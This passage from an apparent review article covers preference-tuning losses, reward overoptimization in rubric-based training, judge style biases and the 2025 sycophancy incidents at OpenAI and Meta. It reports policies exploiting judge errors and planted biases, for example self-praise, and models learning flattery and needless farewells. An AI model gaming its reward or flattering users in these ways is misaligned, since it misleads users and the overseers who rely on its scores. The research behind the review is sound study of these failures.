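They tested the idea with very small neural networks and 2,000 simulated prompts, each with two answers. When they added the same bonus to both answers for half of the prompts, networks trained with pairwise losses ranked answers more accurately than those trained with the other losses. The difference was clearest with three hidden units, unclear with one, and absent with more than four. Without the bonus, all the losses did equally well. They suggest that chat was too hard for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, that summarization was easy enough for any loss, and that chat with the 8-billion-parameter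 model was in between.

The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but the evidence from real models is weaker. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, scores depended more on the prompt under pairwise losses, as the explanation predicts, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. The team also had no independent measure of how hard a task was for a given model, so the explanation fits almost any experiment, whether or not it finds a gap.

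If the explanation is right, the advantage and the fault of a pairwise loss both come from constraining only the difference between scores. When the scores are implicit rewards, lowering both scores for a prompt makes both answers less likely. A pairwise loss permits this, so likelihood displacement can occur, while a pointwise loss discourages it but uses some of the training to control individual scores instead of improving the ranking.

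The experiments cover only fixed datasets in which every prompt has both a preferred and a rejected answer, which is where a pairwise loss should do best. Gorbatovski and colleagues also left out KTO and BCO. Of the methods tested, APO-Zero is the closest to KTO, and it had the best pointwise result on ArenaHard. BCO's single shift for the whole dataset can't remove differences between prompts. KTO and BCO might therefore have trailed the pairwise losses, but this is a guess based on related methods.

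### KTO and DPO on unfamiliar material

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included KTO in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on one kind of material and tested them on another. For KTO, they split preference pairs into separately marked responses. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to summarize Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. The measure was how often GPT-5-nano rated the model's summary better than a human one.

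| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

KTO scored lower than DPO on both the Reddit posts and the new material, and its score dropped almost as much from one to the other. GRPO's score dropped much less, but mainly because it did worse on the Reddit posts. Its reward model also used the ordinary pairwise loss, so GRPO's stability can't come from dropping the score difference. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that stability to training on the policy's own latest answers instead of a fixed set.

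KTO did better than DPO when the training data came from a stronger model. The team had a larger model write news summaries and treated these as preferred to the original human-written ones. Training only to imitate the new summaries gave a win rate of 83.4% on news articles. Adding preference training on the same data gave 83.0% with KTO and 78.5% with DPO. KTO therefore preserved what the model had learned from imitation, while DPO undid some of it, and neither improved on imitation alone.

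DPO had a more serious failure in a safety test with OLMo-3-7B. After imitation training, 95.6% of the model's answers to prompts about violence passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Adding DPO lowered the figure to 63.1%, while adding KTO or ORPO kept it above 95%. DPO caused no such drop with Llama. Likelihood displacement could have caused the drop with OLMo, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't report the probabilities that would confirm it. ORPO avoided the drop even though it keeps the score difference, perhaps because the version they used still imitates the preferred answer.

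KTO also did well on safety without the stronger model's data. When OLMo was trained only on preferences about cybercrime, with no imitation, 76.5% of its answers about violence passed the filter with KTO, compared with 58.1% with DPO. The methods differed little on a third task, answering cooking questions after training on engineering questions.

Preference training also made the models' answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama write 16 summaries of each text and measured how much they differed in meaning, where 0 is no difference. Imitation alone scored 0.46, ORPO 0.32 and DPO 0.24. With preferences based on the stronger model's summaries, the methods that learn from fixed answers, which include KTO, all fell to 0.07 or 0.08. About one summary in ten followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses". Marking answers separately offers little protection against this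 when all the good answers come from one model with a recognizable style.

### KTO and DPO on code

Code allows a cleaner comparison because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each problem and kept at most one passing and one failing solution. They used the resulting pairs for DPO and the individual pass or fail marks for KTO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two hard benchmarks.

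| Model | BigCodeBench Hard: DPO | BigCodeBench Hard: KTO | LiveCodeBench: DPO | LiveCodeBench: KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |

KTO and DPO performed practically equally. Each of KTO's leads on BigCodeBench Hard amounts to one of its 148 problems. On LiveCodeBench, the largest difference was 0.4 points, less than the typical variation of 0.6 points when the team retrained KTO on the 3-billion-parameter model with different random seeds. The comparison also wasn't perfectly matched, because KTO could also learn from problems that had only passing or only failing solutions, and it used twice DPO's learning rate.

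A more convincing benefit came from grading parts of an answer separately. A failing program may contain three correct functions and one faulty one, and KTO normally penalizes all four. Nechnech and colleagues tested each function and added a KTO term for each, so training could reinforce the correct functions and discourage only the faulty one. Averaged over three training runs, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 11.3% to 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 10.9% to 12.3% on LiveCodeBench.

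The marks usually identified the real fault. Replacing the functions marked bad with correct versions repaired 74.9% of the failing programs examined, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%. A pairwise loss could also target parts of a program, but it would need a better version of each part to compare with the worse one.

Weighting good and bad answers differently can also hurt training. Because the training data contained about 2.5 good marks on functions for every bad one, Nechnech and colleagues tried multiplying the weight on failed programs by 2.5. The model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 4.9%, although its scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. They suspect that training emphasized avoiding failures too much and reinforcing successes too little. Gradient entanglement may be a related cause, since extra weight on a bad answer also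 lowers the probability of good answers with similar gradients. Both explanations are tentative because the result comes from a single run with no record of the probabilities.

### Repairs that keep the margin

Developers can also counter likelihood displacement by extending a pairwise loss with a term that rewards the preferred answer's probability. This raises $d_w$ without changing $d_l$. Yuan and colleagues tested four existing methods of this kind, and the preferred answers became more likely under all four. They propose dividing each answer's gradient by the gradient's norm. In the earlier example, this would make the preferred answer's weight twice the rejected answer's, which is within the range that moves both probabilities in the right direction. They also propose applying the loss only to the words that distinguish the two answers, since shared words cause much of the entanglement.

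Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine protection for both answers with a margin. Their loss has three parts:

- The first part rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely.
- The second penalizes it for making any word of the rejected answer extremely unlikely. A token with a probability of 1% incurs about 150 times the penalty of one with a probability of 50%.
- The third increases the margin and switches off once the margin reaches a set size.

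The second part partly protects the rejected answer, because a rejected answer usually contains plenty of correct grammar and some sound reasoning, and Afanasyev and Iov want to avoid making the model worse at either. With their settings, when the two answers have equal scores, the penalty on a token with 1% probability outweighs the margin term and pushes the token's probability back up.

Three small models were trained on UltraFeedback, and the results were compared with those from DPO and SimPO. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10, and Arena-Hard gives a win rate as a percentage.

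| Model | Benchmark | Imitation only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

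SLIME had the best score in five of the six rows, and DPO had the best in the other. Removing the term that protects the preferred answer lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. Afanasyev and Iov conclude that the pairwise methods made the models "unlearn" good answers, but they infer this from the benchmark scores and don't report how the answers' probabilities changed.

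Poor settings for the competing methods may explain much of SLIME's lead. Afanasyev and Iov used one fixed configuration for DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$. On the same Llama model and dataset, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result with $\beta = 0.01$ and twice the learning rate. SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on Gemma also looks more like the result of a bad configuration than a general fault, since a tuned SimPO had the highest ArenaHard score among the eight losses on the larger Llama.

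Rewarding the preferred answer too strongly can also do harm. Gorbatovski and colleagues applied ORPO to a Llama 8B model that had already been trained by imitation. The model scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO's original imitation term and 24.1 without it. A similar term helped in SLIME, perhaps because it has a tenth of the weight of the margin term.

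## Whether the alternatives resist reward hacking

Reward hacking might be a fault of learning from score differences, or it might happen whenever developers optimize an imperfect measure hard enough. Rubrics provide the clearest test, because a judge can score each answer without comparing it to another. Several teams ran this test in 2026, and quality rose and then fell, as it had with conventional reward models. Researchers have tested good-or-bad marks, ordinal reward models and Nash methods much less.

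### Why any measure can mislead

An answer can score highly because it is good or because its score contains an error in its favour, and optimization favours both. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, but each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The top answer will typically score about 3.2 points above average despite being no better than the rest. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the top answer will score about 4.6 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 points above average.

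Random errors of this kind make improvements smaller than they look, but they don't make quality fall. Quality falls when the errors get worse as the policy moves towards unusual answers, or when the policy learns to exploit a consistent bias. Both can happen whether the measure comes from comparisons, ratings or written criteria. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that a Bradley-Terry reward can lead to overoptimization with a finite dataset, even though it would approach the true reward with unlimited data.

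Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that applies however developers turn comparisons into a reward. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assume that a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the average improvement in true quality can't exceed

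$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1, $p$ is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the data can support an improvement of at most 3.9, however far the policy moves.

The $2M$ in the formula is the largest number of different answers that $M$ comparisons can cover. The proof depends on that number, not on the data being comparisons, so a similar limit should apply to ratings or marks. However, the model assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which isn't true of real text. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the improvement, and doesn't show that quality must fall once the policy reaches it.

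### Training against a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics and GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. They trained separate copies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to check the model's answers to 300 test prompts in each field. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, considerably more often than the weak judge did.

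The team wanted to know how much of the policy's new credit was undeserved. They counted a criterion as newly credited if the training judge accepted it at the current check but had not accepted it at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a policy earns new credit on criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 30%. The measure is conservative because credit counts as deserved if even one panel member approves it.

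| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge in medicine, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate could rise even if the policy didn't exploit more errors. If the judge makes the same number of mistakes at each check while real improvement slows, those mistakes make up more of the new credit. The panel's overall scores are therefore important too. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it.

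The policy trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and a different judge did the scoring. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. In a separate test of agreement with medical and science experts, where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one about 75. The panel is therefore more reliable than the weak judge but apparently no more reliable than the strong one, so some of the credit it rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved.

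Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of judging error:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29%, the judge accepted related material instead of the specific point required.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of errors less often.

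In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether judges give credit for missing content. In one example, a rubric requires a chatbot to ask where a patient lives. The chatbot only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*, and found that judges can also give it for empty assurances and generic safety advice.

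They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything the criterion required. As a control, they deleted only generic statements from the same answers. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

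Surprisingly few answers therefore lost credit when the required content was deleted. Some edits may have left traces of that content, but this is unlikely to explain why so many answers kept their credit.

One undeserved credit can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. In the earlier GRPO example, training reinforced an answer because it scored 9 and its group averaged 7.5. If five of the answer's points were for content it didn't contain, its correct score would be 4, below the group's corrected average of 6.25, so training should have discouraged it.

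### Adding a known bias

These experiments infer judging errors from disagreements between models or from edited answers. In a controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The team tested four features: certain words, a certain format, a certain tone and praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, making eight settings.

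Hacking appeared in six of the eight cases, where the training reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were the tone bias in instruction following and the format bias in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced these features in those settings, so training had little to reinforce.

Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began sooner when the feature often appeared in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the useful parts of those answers. Hacking began by step 116 in three settings where good and bad answers were about equally likely to have the feature, and after step 450 in two others where the odds of finding it were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. This pattern is plausible but comes from only six runs.

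The table shows final scores on two benchmarks, IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. A dash marks the settings without hacking.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bias towards certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bias towards a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bias towards a tone | – | 43.2 |

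The added bias was the only planned difference from the clean runs, so this is the best evidence that a judge's bias can cause hacking. But the bonus was large, because the team counted any answer with a clean score above 0.5 as a success. Natural biases may do less damage or take longer to have an effect.

The damage may not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the one trained on the clean score got 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may favor the same habits the hacked models learned.

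They also built an AI agent that used training logs without the clean score to estimate when hacking began. Its best version identified a start in all six runs. Four estimates fell within the reference ranges, and the other two missed by a combined 11 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at one training step at a time missed three of the six cases.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the strong judge. When the panel of three judges used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse.

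| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than every way it could go wrong. After training, answers met 42.5% of the "include this" criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

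Answers that included more of the required content tended to make more false claims, but they made more claims overall, and the proportion of false claims was no higher. The trained model may therefore have made more errors without becoming less accurate per claim.

The judges working without a rubric still had a detailed prompt, with instructions to penalize padding, count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These are reasonable standards, but different instructions might have produced a less lopsided result.

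The result was also weaker on HealthBench questions. Training raised the model's score under the doctors' rubrics from 21% to 31%, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts with a clear verdict. Whether training improved the model therefore depends partly on the standard used.

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion, then revises the rubric to catch the fault. One rubric checked only whether an answer named the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia could get full marks. The revised rubric also checked the continent.

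Across nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. When the model described possible faults without writing a bad answer, accuracy was only 71.7%. When the team trained three small models with several kinds of rubric, the revised rubrics gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that controlled for length or style. This is indirect evidence that they reduce hacking, because the final scores don't show whether quality peaked and then fell during training.

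### Changing the reward during training

A fixed rubric scores the policy on the same criteria at every step, so one trick can keep earning credit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, using both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. This pattern could arise if the stronger judge became harsher as the policy's style changed, but not if it was always too harsh by the same amount. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak, and every late answer reached the length limit, so unfinished answers may explain part of the fall.

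Their remedy is to remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns credit only some of the time.

On average, removing half the criteria halves every answer's lead over its group. GRPO's rescaling cancels this, so any effect must come from the added randomness. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the method keeps each criterion with probability one half, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Answers that are better in several ways therefore receive a steadier signal. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and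 don't claim to have established the mechanism.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

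Rubric Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. With about half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared to 21.5 points with the full rubric.

Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a KL penalty achieved nothing that stopping early couldn't. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training judge's score keeps rising.

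Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a better judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. If training is working, this likelihood should rise. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Comparing performance with and without the rubric also showed how much room for improvement remained. The original medical model scored 0.75 on the panel's scale when it could see the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 0.38 without it.

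Removing criteria works less well when several ask for the same thing. If two criteria reward clear organization, removing each independently with probability one half leaves at least one in place 75% of the time. Removing them together with the same probability leaves that reward in place only 50% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that removing similar criteria as a group improved results at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers produced a medical score of 27.0% late in training, below the 28.2% for ordinary training.

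Fan and Yoon's judge gives three separate scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score determines the credit, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 earn 0.2. Between training stages, the system also revises the rubric by clarifying vague criteria and giving more weight to the kinds of requirement the policy often fails.

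Three small models trained with MetaRubric were 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, came within 1.8, 0.4 and 1.2 points of MetaRubric. Changing how training uses the scores may therefore help almost as much as changing the judge and rubric, at least on this test.

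Updating the rubric seems to matter more than checking the evidence. On HealthBench-Hard, one model lost 3.2 points when Fan and Yoon froze the criteria and weights, and 1.2 points when they removed the evidence checks. A fresh copy trained using only the final rubric scored 9.0%, barely above the original model's 8.8% and below the 10.6% from ordinary GRPO. A rubric adapted to a model's late mistakes may be poorly suited to the start of training. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

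### Ratings, marks and Nash methods

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, make a reward model harder to exploit. A policy might get a high overall score with a bad answer, but it should be harder to get high scores on several qualities at once without writing a good one. They optimized against each reward model on unfamiliar prompts and tracked quality with a larger model trained on human preferences.

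When the reward was the average of a Bradley-Terry model and a separate ratings model, quality rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but best-of-$n$ results were worse than with Bradley-Terry alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the ratings model, which had less training data. A single network trained on comparisons and ratings worked best for both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$.

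This supports adding ratings to comparisons, but not replacing comparisons with ratings, because every reward model in the test used the Bradley-Terry loss for at least part of its training. The best-of-$n$ test also stopped at 405 answers, far fewer than the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used, so it couldn't detect a decline that began at a larger $n$.

No one appears to have published an overoptimization curve for an ordinal reward model. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes Bradley-Terry as a special case, so its form alone can't guarantee protection against reward hacking. Sun, Shen and Ton tested classifiers by using them to choose the best of 500 answers, but a result at one level of optimization doesn't show whether quality had already peaked with fewer answers.

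KTO and BCO also seem to lack published overoptimization curves. The main 2024 study of overoptimization without a separate reward model tested DPO and other margin-based losses. The reference point that Ethayarajh and colleagues built into KTO might help it resist overoptimization, as might a gradient that shrinks once a good answer scores well. But DPO's gradient also shrinks as the margin grows, and DPO still overoptimizes.

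Neither feature corrects a bias in the marks. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to the training reward for a ChatGPT update, then had to withdraw the update because it flattered users. That system used reinforcement learning, so the incident isn't a test of KTO, but it suggests that people's marks can also be exploited.

The evidence for Nash methods comes from comparing finished policies. Munos and colleagues trained several policies with one preference model and evaluated them with another. A policy trained to beat one fixed opponent did poorly against most of the others. The researchers suspected "preference hacking", meaning that the policy had learned to exploit the preference model when compared with that particular opponent. A version of Nash-MD, whose opponent changes during training, did best under both preference models. A changing opponent may therefore make some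 exploits less useful, but these comparisons don't show what would happen with longer training.

A fair test would have to continue training with each method after quality peaks. Comparing quality at the same KL divergence wouldn't be enough. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy can move far from its starting point without raising its reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. Comparing each method's highest quality, and how much of it remains after further training, would be more informative.

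## Whether length bias and flattery persist

A policy can often raise its reward by writing longer or more flattering answers, even if the answers are no better. Judging one answer at a time should reduce the biases toward length and flattery if they come from comparing answers. But if they come from the people and models doing the judging, they should appear under any method that relies on the same judges.

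### How style sways a comparison

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against pairwise comparison. The study tested four open-weight models as judges: Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 72 billion. Each judge evaluated pairs of answers that six older chatbots had given to the 80 MT-Bench questions, both by choosing the better answer and by scoring each separately from 1 to 7.

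OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of three styles. An *assertive* rewrite sounded more confident, a *prolix* one used denser and more technical language, and a *sycophantic* one was more polite and supportive. The model was told to leave the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. When the judges evaluated the pairs again, the rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

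The gap was similar for all four judges, but the styles are only loosely related to length bias and flattery. The prolix rewrite added complexity as well as length, and the sycophantic one added courtesy without endorsing any of a user's false beliefs.

The three styles also had almost identical effects on comparisons, between 34.9% and 35.5%, as one would expect if any rewrite by a stronger model could change the verdict. The test had no neutral rewrite to rule this out, and MT-Bench has no answer key to show which verdicts were wrong.

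A second test has an answer key. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, such as a required number of paragraphs, so that a program could check whether an answer complied. They told the judges to assess only the rules. When two answers both followed every rule, judges who scored them separately gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges who compared them directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although their instructions allowed ties.

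The team then set a compliant answer against one that broke some of the rules but sounded assertive. The two larger judges became much less accurate when comparing the two answers, especially if the bad answer broke only one or two rules. Their accuracy hardly changed when they scored each answer separately. In this test the judges were clearly making mistakes, and they made more of them when comparing.

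Near-ties probably explain much of the difference. Suppose two answers both deserve a 5, and a judge's bias toward confidence adds 0.2 points to the more confident one. Both still score 5 when rounded to whole numbers. But if the judge has to choose between them, this small bias is enough to make the confident answer win every time.

Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded the judges' scores before counting ties, because the scores were averages weighted by probability, which would rarely match exactly. Rounding hides the bias toward confident answers without removing it, which matters if a developer trains on the scores. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so if four confident answers score 5.2 and four equally good ones score 5.0, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 7 and 3.

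The study tested judges but did not train any policies on their verdicts. The nearest it came was a simulated leaderboard. When the team made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores. Unlike many newer judges, the ones tested did not write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

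### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Marks on single answers can reward flattery too, as the ChatGPT update mentioned earlier suggests. OpenAI finished releasing the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' marks probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

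For example, suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and two points higher on users' marks. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer comes out 0.4 points behind. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it comes out 0.2 points ahead, so training encourages flattery even though nobody added a reward for it.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It normally judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so part of the evidence for release probably came from the same kind of rating that the new reward used. Side-by-side preferences don't seem to have revealed the sycophancy either.

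This case is good evidence that ratings of single answers can reward agreeableness. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward, because OpenAI didn't report on a version that left out only that reward and kept the other changes. We also can't tell whether comparisons had been protecting users, because OpenAI didn't say what kind of data its primary reward came from.

### Training on heart reactions

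An experiment at Meta comes closer to measuring the effect of users' marks alone. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand receives one. The team collected a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a classifier on single answers to predict whether each would get a heart.

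They added this prediction to two ordinary reward models they had trained on comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" | Change in length |
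|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | +1% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | −2% |

The method achieved its immediate aim, although the smaller gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%). The larger gain was from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million answers. The biggest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual company.

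The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Both models trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in every message while the user was still talking. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to about 13% for both. The heart classifier also seemed poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone.

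This result shows that people can favour warmth over substance when they mark responses. The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight, though that score comes from another reward model, which has its own biases. The team didn't test whether the model endorsed users' mistaken beliefs, so the result isn't a direct measurement of sycophancy.

The goodbyes have a more specific cause. People often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the classifier learned to associate hearts with farewells. Comparing two answers to the same message would probably have avoided this error. If a user has just said goodnight, both answers are likely to say goodbye, so the farewell can't explain why one is preferred.

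Answer length, by contrast, hardly changed. Before training, Han and colleagues had checked that the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). Training on marks for single answers therefore doesn't have to make answers longer, at least when developers check for length bias first.

The team also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single marks instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A classifier trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. If single marks preserve nearly all the information about what people prefer, they probably also preserve most of people's biases, but the experiment measured only accuracy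 and didn't test this.

### Judges that prefer machine-written text

AI judges often rate machine-written text above the work of skilled people. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that language models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. Meta's larger test, first described in September 2026, shows that replacing comparisons with a rubric can strengthen this tendency.

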